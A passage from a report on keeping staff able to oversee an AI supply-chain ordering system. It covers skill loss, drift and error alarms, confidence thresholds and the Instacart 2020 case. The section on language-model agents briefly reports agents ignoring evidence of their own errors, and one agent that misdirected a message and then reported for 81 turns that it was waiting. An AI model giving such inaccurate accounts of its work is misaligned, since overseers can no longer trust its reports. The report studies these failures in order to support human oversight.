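The study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that this extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below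 the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI, but deskilling could have done the same if the AI made up for only part of it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. After it was removed, their rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct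 evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

The two results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that people may regain their skills once they work unaided again. That would only partly reassure the wholesaler, whose planners would need their skills on the first day of a canal closure.

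The Polish result also casts doubt on occasional manual practice as a solution for companies. The doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI, far more unaided work than one manual day a month would provide. If the AI did cause the drop, regular practice didn't prevent it.

### What pilots forgot and what they kept

Some skills survive disuse much better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. With the autopilot and its on-screen guidance both off, they strayed from their assigned altitude on 10% of occasions during arrival, compared with 2% on autopilot, and the difference could be due to chance.

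Navigation was much worse. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. They could still operate the old radio equipment, but they made mistakes because they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to do the intellectual work of building a mental picture of the flight and keeping it up to date.

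Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots a faulty altimeter after secretly disabling the warnings that would have flagged it. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't compare the altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots whose regular training included puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

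The study had no earlier scores to compare with, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses. An older experiment makes forgetting a likely explanation. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft had lasted, but their mental calculation, sense of position and recall of procedures had deteriorated significantly. Aviation rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly by sight without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

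For a planner, entering an order and doing its arithmetic are probably the equivalent of flying by hand. A planner who has done both for years will remember most of it, and a one-page guide can supply the rest. If the pilots' results carry over to planning, practice should concentrate on these tasks:

- working out what is in the warehouse and at sea from the original records, without the system's summary;
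- seeing what will happen next, for example that 300 cases of coconut milk will last 15 days and the ship is due in 20;
- finding the wrong record when two of them disagree;
- choosing between bad options, such as which grocers will go short.

Staff might also keep their skills better if they actively follow what the system is doing, as Casner and colleagues suggest. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, though this is only a correlation. A planner could predict the next day's largest orders each afternoon and check the predictions in the morning. However, Casner and colleagues question how long anyone can concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

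### Programmers who learned with an AI assistant

New staff face a different difficulty because they can't refresh skills they never learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. All participants could search the web and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, for which the assistant could write complete solutions. They then took a quiz without AI.

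The programmers who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. They were not significantly faster, although four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding and explaining errors in code, which is closest to an overseer's job. People without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is largely how they learned.

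Results also differed greatly among the people who had the assistant, depending on how they used it:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
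| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. The participants were also working programmers who spent about an hour learning one new tool, which is very different from a trainee learning a trade.

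Other studies have found that AI doesn't always hinder learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and the people who gained most had used it to explain concepts. In trials with 1,222 people, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In medicine, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a small retrospective study of six doctors, found better quality measures in later colonoscopies after training with AI.

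By these standards, using an ordering system is a poor way to learn ordering, because the system supplies finished answers whether or not anyone asks. An apprentice who sees "140 cases" and clicks "approve" all day is much like the programmers who had the AI write everything. The apprentice will learn more by asking why the system subtracted 560 cases, and still more by working out the order before seeing the system's figure.

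### Fewer junior jobs to learn in

Companies may also have fewer juniors to teach. The advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 509 supply-chain leaders between July and October 2025. Of these, 55% expected AI agents to reduce the need for entry-level hiring, 51% expected a shift towards smaller workforces overall, and 86% thought their companies would need new ways to develop future staff.

Those figures are expectations. *AI drives supply chain headcount down* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a later Gartner survey that asked 303 leaders about cuts they had already made. Nearly half of the organisations had reduced headcount over the previous two years, by 10.5% on average, and Gartner names AI as the main reason. Two-thirds of the leaders said the reductions were concentrated at entry level. All the respondents worked for organisations that already used AI, so the survey probably overstates cuts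 across supply chains as a whole. Leaders may also credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway.

Stopping junior hiring entirely seems less common. Gartner (2026) surveyed 110 heads of human resources in late 2025 and found that 22% had at least one business leader who had stopped hiring for entry-level roles because of AI. Relatively few companies have redesigned the jobs that remain. Gibson (2026) reports in *Chief procurement officers stalling on required AI role redesign* that 63% of senior procurement leaders expect AI to improve performance significantly within three years, but only 25% have redesigned jobs because of it.

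Gartner (2026) also predicts that by 2030, three-quarters of the supply-chain organisations that paused entry-level hiring in 2026 will pay premiums of more than 15% for early-career staff. The forecast comes from a firm that sells advice on the subject, so it should carry less weight than the reported cuts. But the reasoning is sound, because a company that trains nobody has to hire people trained elsewhere, and they become harder to find as more companies train nobody.

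If the wholesaler's five planners stay ten years on average, it has to replace one every two years. If a new planner takes 18 months to learn the job, the wholesaler needs an apprentice in training for 18 of every 24 months, so it can't wait until someone resigns to start training a replacement.

### Four remedies

Companies can schedule manual planning days, rotate people between overseeing and deciding, have apprentices decide before they see the system's answer, and record experts' reasons for their decisions. None of these practices appears to have been tested directly on supply-chain planners, and the indirect evidence is uneven.

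On a manual planning day, a planner works out orders without the system. The system's forecasts have to be hidden as well as its orders. Of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off while still following its on-screen guidance, but only two practised with both off. Casner and colleagues thought that following the guidance probably wasn't enough to keep pilots' instrument-reading skills sharp. A planner who types in quantities while looking at the system's forecast would have the same problem. The Polish study is the nearest thing to a test of manual days, and its result was discouraging. A company that adopts them should therefore measure unaided performance rather than assume the practice works.

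Rotation gives each planner regular periods of making real decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation to protect overseers' attention, along with procedures that preserve their knowledge of the work. It is a position paper and doesn't test either recommendation. Rotation takes little extra work where people still make some decisions, as the wholesaler's planners do for new products and suppliers. The main drawback is that planners have to hand over unfinished business, and a supplier may dislike dealing with a different person each week.

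The case for having apprentices decide first is stronger, because randomised experiments support parts of it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who worked without AI learned more, and in the trials with 1,222 people, the harm was concentrated among those who asked the AI for solutions. None of these experiments tested, over months of work, the full sequence of deciding, seeing the system's answer and discussing the difference.

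Recording experts' reasons preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when they leave. After an unusual decision, the planner writes down what they noticed, what else they considered and what they expected to happen, and someone adds the outcome later. A record might read, "Gave the last 100 cases to the small grocers, because the larger ones have another supplier." Apprentices can read the facts, make their own choice and then compare it with the expert's. No experiment described here supports this practice. Experts can't always explain what they noticed, and the records go out of date when suppliers or customers change.

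### A month's schedule for five planners

The invented wholesaler could fit all four remedies into a four-week rota. Planners A to E take turns:

| Week | Manual half-day | Fault-finding hour | Decides on new products and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B, on different days | Everyone, in turn | C |
| 2 | C | – | D |
| 3 | D | Everyone, in turn | E |
| 4 | E | – | A |

B takes the deciding role in the first week of the next month, and the rota continues from there.

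In a manual half-day, the planner works out 20 orders from the original records at ten minutes each, then spends 40 minutes comparing them with the system's. The system still sends the real orders, so mistakes by a planner who is out of practice do no harm. In the fault-finding hour, the planner gets a set of conflicting records with all warnings turned off, and has to find the cause and decide what to do. The fault should be different every time, because the pilots gained so little from their usual training.

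| Activity | Calculation | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Manual half-days | 5 planners × 4 hours | 20 |
| Fault-finding | 5 planners × 2 hours | 10 |
| Weekly handovers | 4 handovers × 2 people × 1 hour | 8 |
| Recording reasons | 5 planners × 10 records × 6 minutes | 5 |
| Total for planners | | 43 |
| Preparing the fault-finding cases | Data analyst | 4 |

The 43 hours are 5.4% of the planners' 800 working hours. Including the analyst's time, the schedule costs £1,410 a month, or £16,920 a year, at £30 an hour.

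Manual practice need not reduce the number of orders the team reviews. A planner who spends half a day on it has four hours left, enough for 80 reviews instead of the usual 120. The other four planners can each take ten more reviews, which adds half an hour to their day. Only one planner should be away from the queue at a time, and the wholesaler should cancel the practice during a disruption.

An apprentice adds to the cost. If an experienced planner spends half an hour a day discussing the apprentice's orders, that takes ten hours a month, which costs £300 on top of the apprentice's pay. Once the apprentice can review orders alone, their work offsets part of this cost.

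The monthly interval is a guess. The flying experiment suggests that four months without practice is too long for reasoning skills, but planning is a different job from flying. The wholesaler can check whether monthly practice is enough by scoring the manual orders against what grocers later bought. If the scores fall over several months, it should change the exercises or hold them more often, but if they stay level, it can try a longer gap.

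### Skills that aren't worth keeping

A company can let some skills fade, because practice takes time every month and a reliable system may need a person to take over only once in several years. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can easily correct syntax errors with AI or a web search, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less in future. Planners may also be able to let some skills fade if the company has a fallback mode, a simpler way of making decisions that it agrees on in advance.

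If the software crashes for a day, the wholesaler can repeat last week's routine orders. Five planners could not calculate 10,000 lines by hand, however well they had practised. But repeating last week's orders would be useless if a canal closed, because those orders were based on ships arriving on time.

To decide whether to keep practising a skill, a company can ask three questions:

1. When the system fails, would a practised planner do much better than the fallback?
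2. Would the company need the skill before its planners could relearn it, or before it could bring in someone who has it?
3. Is the loss that practice prevents greater than the cost of practising?

The skill is worth practising if all three answers are yes. The third needs a rough calculation:

yearly value of practice = times the skill is needed per year × loss avoided each time

The loss avoided is the difference between what the fallback would lose and what a practised planner would lose. With invented figures for the wholesaler:

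| Skill | Times needed per year | Loss avoided each time | Yearly value | Yearly cost of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating routine orders by hand | 2 | £400 | £800 | £1,800 |
| Tracing stock and rationing it when a route closes | 0.5 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £12,240 |

The £1,800 pays for each planner to practise for an hour a month, and the £12,240 pays for the half-days and fault-finding in the schedule. The wholesaler should drop the calculation practice and keep the rest.

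The second result depends heavily on the estimates. If a route closes every four years instead of every two, the yearly value falls to £10,000 and the full schedule costs more than it saves. The same happens if practice preserves only half of the benefit, which is a real possibility given the Polish study. In either case, the wholesaler could hold the exercises every two months and check whether the planners' scores fall.

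This test suits skills that planners need only when the system fails. Other skills also help them catch errors in its orders every day, so the company should count that benefit when deciding whether to keep them. For instance, apprentices should still learn to calculate an order by hand. They don't need to practise it every month, but if they have never done it, they will struggle to see how a wrong lead time affects an order.

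## Detecting that conditions have moved outside the training data

Planners who have kept their manual skills still need to know when to use them. An organisation can't rely on the system to warn planners that conditions have changed, so it needs separate ways to detect this. The simplest is to record the conditions in which it tested the system and raise an alarm when current conditions differ.

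### A list of tested conditions

Engineers call the conditions in which a system should work its operational design domain, a term most common in work on self-driving vehicles. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) describes software that looks for welding defects in photographs. Experts set limits on the image's brightness, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part could be out of position (5 mm). Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train manufacturer Alstom, think every AI system would benefit from such limits.

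The invented wholesaler's list might look like this:

| Condition | Tested range | Source of the current value |
|---|---|---|
| Products | At least 26 weeks of sales history | Product records |
| Volume | Between half and twice the sales of the same week last year | Sales records |
| Lead time by sea | 30 to 40 days | Shipping company's expected arrival dates |
| Suppliers | At least ten earlier deliveries | Delivery records |
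| Rules | No rationing, import ban or new tariff | A planner's weekly check of official notices |

The ranges have to come from tests. The wholesaler can rerun the system on past orders and note under which conditions shortages and leftover stock stayed acceptable. If no past delivery took more than 40 days, the wholesaler has no evidence about how well the system orders when delivery takes 47 days.

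The source of each value affects how early the alarm comes. When a canal closes, the shipping company updates its expected arrival dates within days. If the wholesaler calculated lead times from completed deliveries instead, its recorded lead time would stay at 35 days until the first late ship arrived, perhaps weeks later.

NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to document a system's operating limits, monitor for conditions outside them and decide in advance what happens after an alert. It also advises them to log the input data whenever someone uses the system beyond its limits. An auditor could use that log to see how often the wholesaler's system ran outside its tested range and whether anyone responded.

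Conditions on the list can still be unfamiliar to the system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. Its makers did not plan for Chinese signs, but it may also fail to recognise a rare European sign, which they did plan for, because the training images included few examples. At the wholesaler, a Christmas promotion on a product with a 40-day lead time could satisfy every row of the table even if that combination never appeared in the training data. Automatic checks on the data can find some of these gaps.

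### Checks on inputs

An input check compares incoming data with older data. The most basic checks look for missing records, wrong units and unknown product codes. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, includes such checks because they can run before anyone knows the actual sales.

Other checks compare whole distributions. A common one is the population stability index, which divides the data into bands and adds up the changes in their shares:

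index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the wholesaler normally sells 70% of its products at full price, 20% at a small discount and 10% at a large one. After a rival opens nearby, the shares become 50%, 25% and 25%. The three bands contribute 0.07, 0.01 and 0.14, so the index is 0.22, just above the usual alarm level of 0.2.

That alarm can go off even when the forecasts are as accurate as before. If the system already accounts for how grocers respond to discounts, it may handle the new mix well. According to The Batch, an AI newsletter, in 2020 surges in purchases of power tools and gardening supplies triggered alerts in fraud-detection software, and the maker had to revise its models because the surges had become normal.

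Input checks can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew a random batch from the same set of income records every day for 30 days. The stability index gave an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. The index used ten bands, so each band held only about five records from a batch of 50, and chance alone could easily double or halve a band's share.

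Another check, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, did better. It compares the share of records below each value in the old and new data and takes the largest gap. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days, and when Singh shifted the ages in the records by 20 years, it gave an alarm on up to 90% of days.

False alarms multiply when a company checks many fields. If each of 20 independent fields has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one that day is

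1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Lowering the chance of a false alarm for each field to 0.25% reduces the total to about 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. Singh also reports this trade-off, but its size is unclear because the paper's detailed results show the same number of false alarms with the ordinary and stricter limits. The wholesaler would probably do better to pool a week of data or a group of products, so that each check has several hundred records, and to leave out fields that barely affect an order.

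Even a perfect input check can miss panic buying. As *Phorecaster365* warns, stable inputs don't prove that their relationship with sales is unchanged.

### Checks on forecast errors

Comparing forecasts with actual sales can catch panic buying, but only after some of it has happened. The sales figures also have to be complete. If only half the shops have reported by noon, a forecast of half the true sales may look perfect. *Phorecaster365* therefore measures errors only once the sales figures are final.

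Stockouts can also hide forecast errors. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 20 cases of coconut milk a day and grocers want 60, but the wholesaler has only 20 left. It sells 20, so the forecast looks correct. When measuring errors, the wholesaler should exclude days when a product sold out or count the orders it turned down as demand. It should also compare expected and actual delivery dates, because sales errors can't be used to detect delays from a closed canal.

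A daily error limit can catch a large change but miss a small one that lasts. A cumulative sum solves this by adding up errors from day to day. Suppose the wholesaler sells 50 boxes of pasta a day, and the usual standard deviation of the forecast error is ten boxes. Each day's error in standard deviations is

z(t) = (boxes sold − boxes forecast) ÷ 10

and the running total is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

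The alarm sounds when the total, S, goes above 5. On ordinary days z averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends subtracting half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. The total isn't allowed to fall below zero, because a month of low sales could then delay the alarm for a later rise. To detect a fall in demand, the wholesaler needs a second total that uses −z.

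If demand rises to 80 boxes a day and stays there, z is 3 and the total grows by 2.5 a day. If it rises to only 60, z is 1 and the total grows by 0.5. Ignoring random noise:

| Day | Total when sales rise to 80 | Total when sales rise to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 (alarm) | 1.5 |
| 10 | – | 5.0 |
| 11 | – | 5.5 (alarm) |

The wholesaler orders pasta every day, and it takes 14 days to arrive. When demand rises, the deliveries for the next two weeks are already on their way, and they were sized for sales of 50 boxes a day. If sales rise to 80, a safety margin of 100 boxes runs out during day 4. The alarm comes on day 3, but extra pasta ordered that evening doesn't arrive until day 17. If sales rise to 60, the margin is gone by the end of day 10, a day before the alarm, and the extra pasta arrives on day 25.

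### The cost of an earlier alarm

Lowering the alarm level from 5 would catch the smaller rise sooner but would also produce more false alarms. *XCHART Statement*, a page from a statistics software manual, gives average times for this type of check that account for random noise. The last column applies these times to 10,000 hypothetical products, each with its own total for rising demand.

| Alarm level | Days to catch a rise of one standard deviation | Days between false alarms for one product | False alarms a day for 10,000 products |
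|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4 | 931 | 11 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 335 | 30 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 118 | 85 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 39 | 259 |

At level 2, the alarm comes about six days earlier than at level 5. But reviewing the 259 false alarms at three minutes each would take 13 of the five planners' 30 review hours each day. For a rise of three standard deviations, the alarm comes only a little over a day earlier at level 2, because level 5 already detects the rise in 2.6 days on average.

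These averages assume that each day's error is unrelated to the next day's. A week of hot weather can push sales of cold drinks above the forecast every day, so false alarms will probably be more frequent in practice. The wholesaler should run the check on last year's sales before it chooses a level.

It can also detect a general change sooner by adding a check on groups of products. Suppose 25 kinds of pasta and rice have unrelated errors of similar size. The errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their average is a fifth of that for one product. If demand for each product rises by one standard deviation, the group's z is 5 and its total reaches 4.5 on day 1 and 9 on day 2, so the alarm sounds on day 2 instead of day 11. The real gain would be smaller, since sales of products in a group tend to rise and fall together. A group check can also miss a problem with one product,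 so it should supplement the individual checks.

### The system's own uncertainty

Some systems estimate how likely their answer is to be right. An organisation can then use a confidence threshold to choose which decisions go to a person, as in the audits of patient records. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains that, for software that identifies molecules, a stricter threshold lowers the error rate among accepted answers but leaves fewer of them.

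For the wholesaler, confidence could mean the system's estimate of the probability that an order is within 20% of what grocers turn out to need. In these invented results, 100 of the day's 10,000 lines are wrong:

| Confidence threshold | Lines the system sends alone | Wrong lines among them | Error rate | Lines for planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 9,800 | 75 | 0.77% | 200 |
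| 0.90 | 9,400 | 50 | 0.53% | 600 |
| 0.95 | 8,500 | 30 | 0.35% | 1,500 |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.20% | 4,000 |

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026) describes the usual way to choose a threshold. The organisation sets the highest error rate it can accept, then picks the threshold that automates the most decisions within that limit. If the wholesaler accepts an error rate of 0.4%, it has to use a threshold of 0.95, which sends planners 1,500 lines a day when they can review only 600. It must then hire more planners, accept more errors or improve the system's confidence estimates.

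The same threshold can have very different effects in different systems. *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) tested a small model trained to copy a larger one in a computer game. A threshold of 0.9 separated easy cases from hard ones well. The small model handled 90.8% of about 30,000 situations alone and agreed with the larger model in 98.4% of those. It agreed in 96.1% of all situations, which implies that it agreed in only about 73% of those it would have passed on.

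In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system that classifies surface defects in factories, a threshold of 0.90 sent 88% of cases to people. This caught both of the system's errors but left only 33 cases for the system to decide alone.

A confidence threshold works best when the system's confidence drops if information is missing. *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction* (2026) describes a small language model that assigns customs codes to goods. With an adequate description of a silicone product, its confidence was at least 99% for every digit of the code. With only the brand and product name, its confidence fell to 50% at the digit that determines the general category. The paper shows three such pairs, which illustrate that a drop in confidence can be a useful warning but don't show how often that warning fails.

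During panic buying, no information is missing, so the system may be as confident as ever even though the error rates in the table no longer hold. The wholesaler should watch the share of lines below the threshold. A jump from 6% to 15% would be a reason to investigate, though the share could stay at 6% even if the system were making more mistakes.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

Some recent research tries to reduce false alarms by ignoring changes that don't make decisions worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) raises an alarm only when

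average error since monitoring began > normal error + tolerance

If pasta forecasts are normally off by 15% and the wholesaler can tolerate another five percentage points, the alarm sounds when the evidence shows that the average error exceeds 20%. The method limits the probability of a false alarm. A new mix of discounts would not trigger it unless the forecasts got worse.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses cases where the true outcomes arrive late or never. Its method uses only the new inputs, so it would help with decisions whose results take months to appear. The paper also proves that the method resists raising alarms over harmless shifts. But like other input checks, it can miss panic buying, so the wholesaler would still need to check actual sales.

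Alam and colleagues combined four checks for shifts in supply chain data and raised an alarm when at least three agreed. On retail sales data, the combination found 97.8% of shifts within 4.2 days. The shifts were artificial, such as an immediate 20% fall in demand, and real disruptions are usually less clear-cut. Three of the checks use forecast errors and only one uses inputs, so the three-vote rule prevents an alarm based on inputs alone, even if a new tariff or an unknown supplier appears before sales change. The wholesaler could use voting for noisy statistical checks and raise an alarm whenever any condition falls outside its list of tested conditions, without a vote.

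### Instacart in 2020

Workers for Instacart, a US grocery delivery company, collect customers' orders from ordinary shops. Instacart doesn't control what is on the shelves, so it uses machine learning to predict whether each item will be there. It had to update its predictions quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic changed how people shopped.

From mid-March 2020, those predictions became increasingly inaccurate. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the company's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted its engineers. Customers who had bought toilet paper only occasionally were suddenly stockpiling it, along with wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, chief technology officer Mark Schaaf reported that the number of ordered items that shoppers found had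 dropped by nearly 30% at the beginning of March.

The engineers shortened the period of past data that the model used, from several weeks to ten days at most according to Vanian, or from 30 days to one week or even three days according to Schaaf. They also adjusted the model's settings and updated its predictions every hour instead of, by Vanian's account, every three hours. Instacart also built a tool that let retailers report the limits they were placing on purchases of some goods.

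By June, accuracy had recovered to only about 85%. Shopping was still changing, and protests after the police killing of George Floyd had just affected which shops were open and what they stocked. The engineers made several changes at once, so we can't tell from the recovery which ones helped. Some of the improvement may have come from shops restocking.

A shorter period makes the data more current but leaves fewer observations, which is a particular problem for items that people rarely buy. Instacart later redesigned the model to estimate an item's usual availability using 7 to 180 days of data, recent departures from it using half a day to 30 days, and the effect of the latest observation. If an item sells too rarely in one shop, the model can use older sales or sales from other shops.

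Instacart explains that a model needs many observations before it adapts to a sudden change. In the meantime, staff can require a higher predicted probability that an item is in stock before customers can order it. This hides some items that are on the shelf but leaves fewer customers without something they ordered. Instacart can set the required probability separately for each retailer, location and product category.

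Instacart had an advantage over the hypothetical wholesaler because its shoppers reported within hours whether an item was in stock, and a better prediction could help the next customer. The wholesaler could update its pasta forecast every hour, but the next 14 days of deliveries would already be on their way.

### AI agents built on language models

A formula for ordering pasta may have a dozen inputs, and the wholesaler can specify the range of values tested for each. An AI agent that reads suppliers' emails may receive almost any text, in any language, with any attachment. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that general-purpose models are so hard to assess because nobody has defined the conditions in which they should work. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they still don't come with a list of tested conditions.

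Agents can also write fluently about things they have misunderstood. Suppose a supplier emails only "status K4", its software's code for a cancelled shipment. The agent might guess that K4 means "shipped" and report, clearly and politely, that the coconut milk is on its way, and a planner would see nothing odd in the wording.

The agent's stated confidence may be little help. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested accepting only a language model's most confident answers and found that this allowed almost no automation if accuracy had to reach 95%. A score based partly on word frequencies, and calibrated (adjusted to match how often the answers are right), allowed the system to handle 42% of cases at that accuracy and 57.5% at 90%.

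Agents may ignore warnings they have already received. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The first error typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In an example from another collection, an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner gave its own chat account that name and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

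Wang and colleagues found that a separate reviewer looking for evidence the agent hadn't used could have caught many of these errors, and so could checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world. At the wholesaler, a second program could check the shipping company's records to see whether the coconut milk is on its way. The study used a language model to classify the failures. It included only failed runs, so it can't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise when the agents were right.

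The wholesaler can make an agent easier to check by limiting what it receives and what it can do. The wholesaler could test it on English emails about delays and prices from known suppliers, and send everything else to a planner. Ordinary software can check the sender, language and attachments. At Trip.com, Liao and colleagues let their agent change a forecast only through a few types of edit, such as raising it for a range of dates. The agent can't change past sales or the original forecast, and the software rejects edits outside the forecast period. These limits make a bad edit easy to find and undo, but they don't stop the agent from making a permitted edit for the wrong reason.

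### What people notice first

Staff often hear about a change before it reaches the data. A planner reads about a blocked canal, a supplier calls to ask for payment in advance, or a grocer who normally takes two cases of pasta orders 20. The table compares these signals with the automatic checks in three earlier examples: the new canned coffee, panic buying and the closed canal.

| Signal | New canned coffee | Panic buying | Closed canal |
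|---|---|---|---|
| Tested-conditions list | Alarm before the first order | Alarm once sales leave the tested range | Alarm when expected arrival dates change |
| Inputs | Alarm for an unknown product code | Probably no alarm | No alarm unless lead times are among the inputs |
| Forecast errors | Alarm after several days of poor forecasts | Alarm within days, unless the product sells out | No alarm from sales |
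| System's uncertainty | Low confidence, if the software can express it | Possibly no change | Probably no change |
| Staff | The buyer knows before the coffee arrives | Drivers hear it from grocers | A planner sees the news |

These reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. A driver may mention empty shelves only to a colleague, and a buyer may leave the supplier's warning in an inbox. The wholesaler should therefore have one form and one phone number for reports, and assign a duty planner to read them, including at weekends.

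Staff can use the form to record what happened, how they know, which products or routes it may affect, and when it will start. They shouldn't have to prove that the system is wrong. The driver knows that three grocers have asked for double their usual order, and the planner can find out whether other grocers are doing the same.

The planner compares the report with the tested-conditions list. If a condition has clearly left its range, the planner raises an alarm straight away. If the report is plausible but uncertain, the planner can make the automatic checks more sensitive for the affected products. Suppose a rumour of a dock strike affects 40 products. Lowering their cumulative-sum alarm level from 5 to 2 would produce about one false alarm a day, but it would catch a rise of one standard deviation in 4.5 days on average instead of 10.4. Making the same change for all 10,000 products would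 produce more false alarms than the team could handle.

Several reports are stronger evidence when their sources are independent. Reports from five colleagues who have read the same article are worth little more than one report, while a driver and a supplier who independently mention shortages provide much stronger evidence. This is why the form includes a question about how the person knows.

The planner should tell the person who sent the report what happened next, even if the ship was found to be on time. People who never hear back will probably stop reporting. The wholesaler should also keep the reports that came to nothing and, after each real disruption, check them for warnings that the planner dismissed. If drivers mentioned pasta shortages a week before the alarm, the planner should respond faster to their reports next time.

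## Rehearsing situations the system has never met

When an alarm sounds, planners may have to respond to an event that nobody at the company has experienced. They can rehearse for events that nobody can foresee, because a company can prepare for an effect without knowing its cause. A fire, a bankruptcy, a strike or new sanctions could each cut the wholesaler off from the same supplier, and the planners would respond in much the same way, by finding out how much stock is left, looking for another supplier and deciding which grocers go short. There are far fewer effects than possible causes: a supplier is gone, demand triples, deliveries slow down, or data stop arriving.

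### How Ford ranked its suppliers without probabilities

In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a company that supplied one of Ford's suppliers, and Ford had to halt worldwide production of one of its most profitable product lines. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project to calculate what a disruption at any supplier would cost Ford. A traditional analysis starts with the likelihood of each event. Ford's managers estimated that such an analysis would take two or three years for the more than 4,000 sites that supply the company directly, and that the results would be obsolete by then.

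The new method relies on two durations. Time to recover is how long a site needs to return to full operation after a disruption. Time to survive is the longest that the company can keep going without any loss if that site stops. The software removes one site at a time for its full time to recover, then searches for the response that loses least, such as moving stock or using other suppliers. In its simplest form, the calculation for each product is

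lost sales = daily demand × time to recover − stock − output from other plants in that time

with a minimum of zero. The software weights each product's lost sales by its profit margin and finds the production plan with the smallest total loss.

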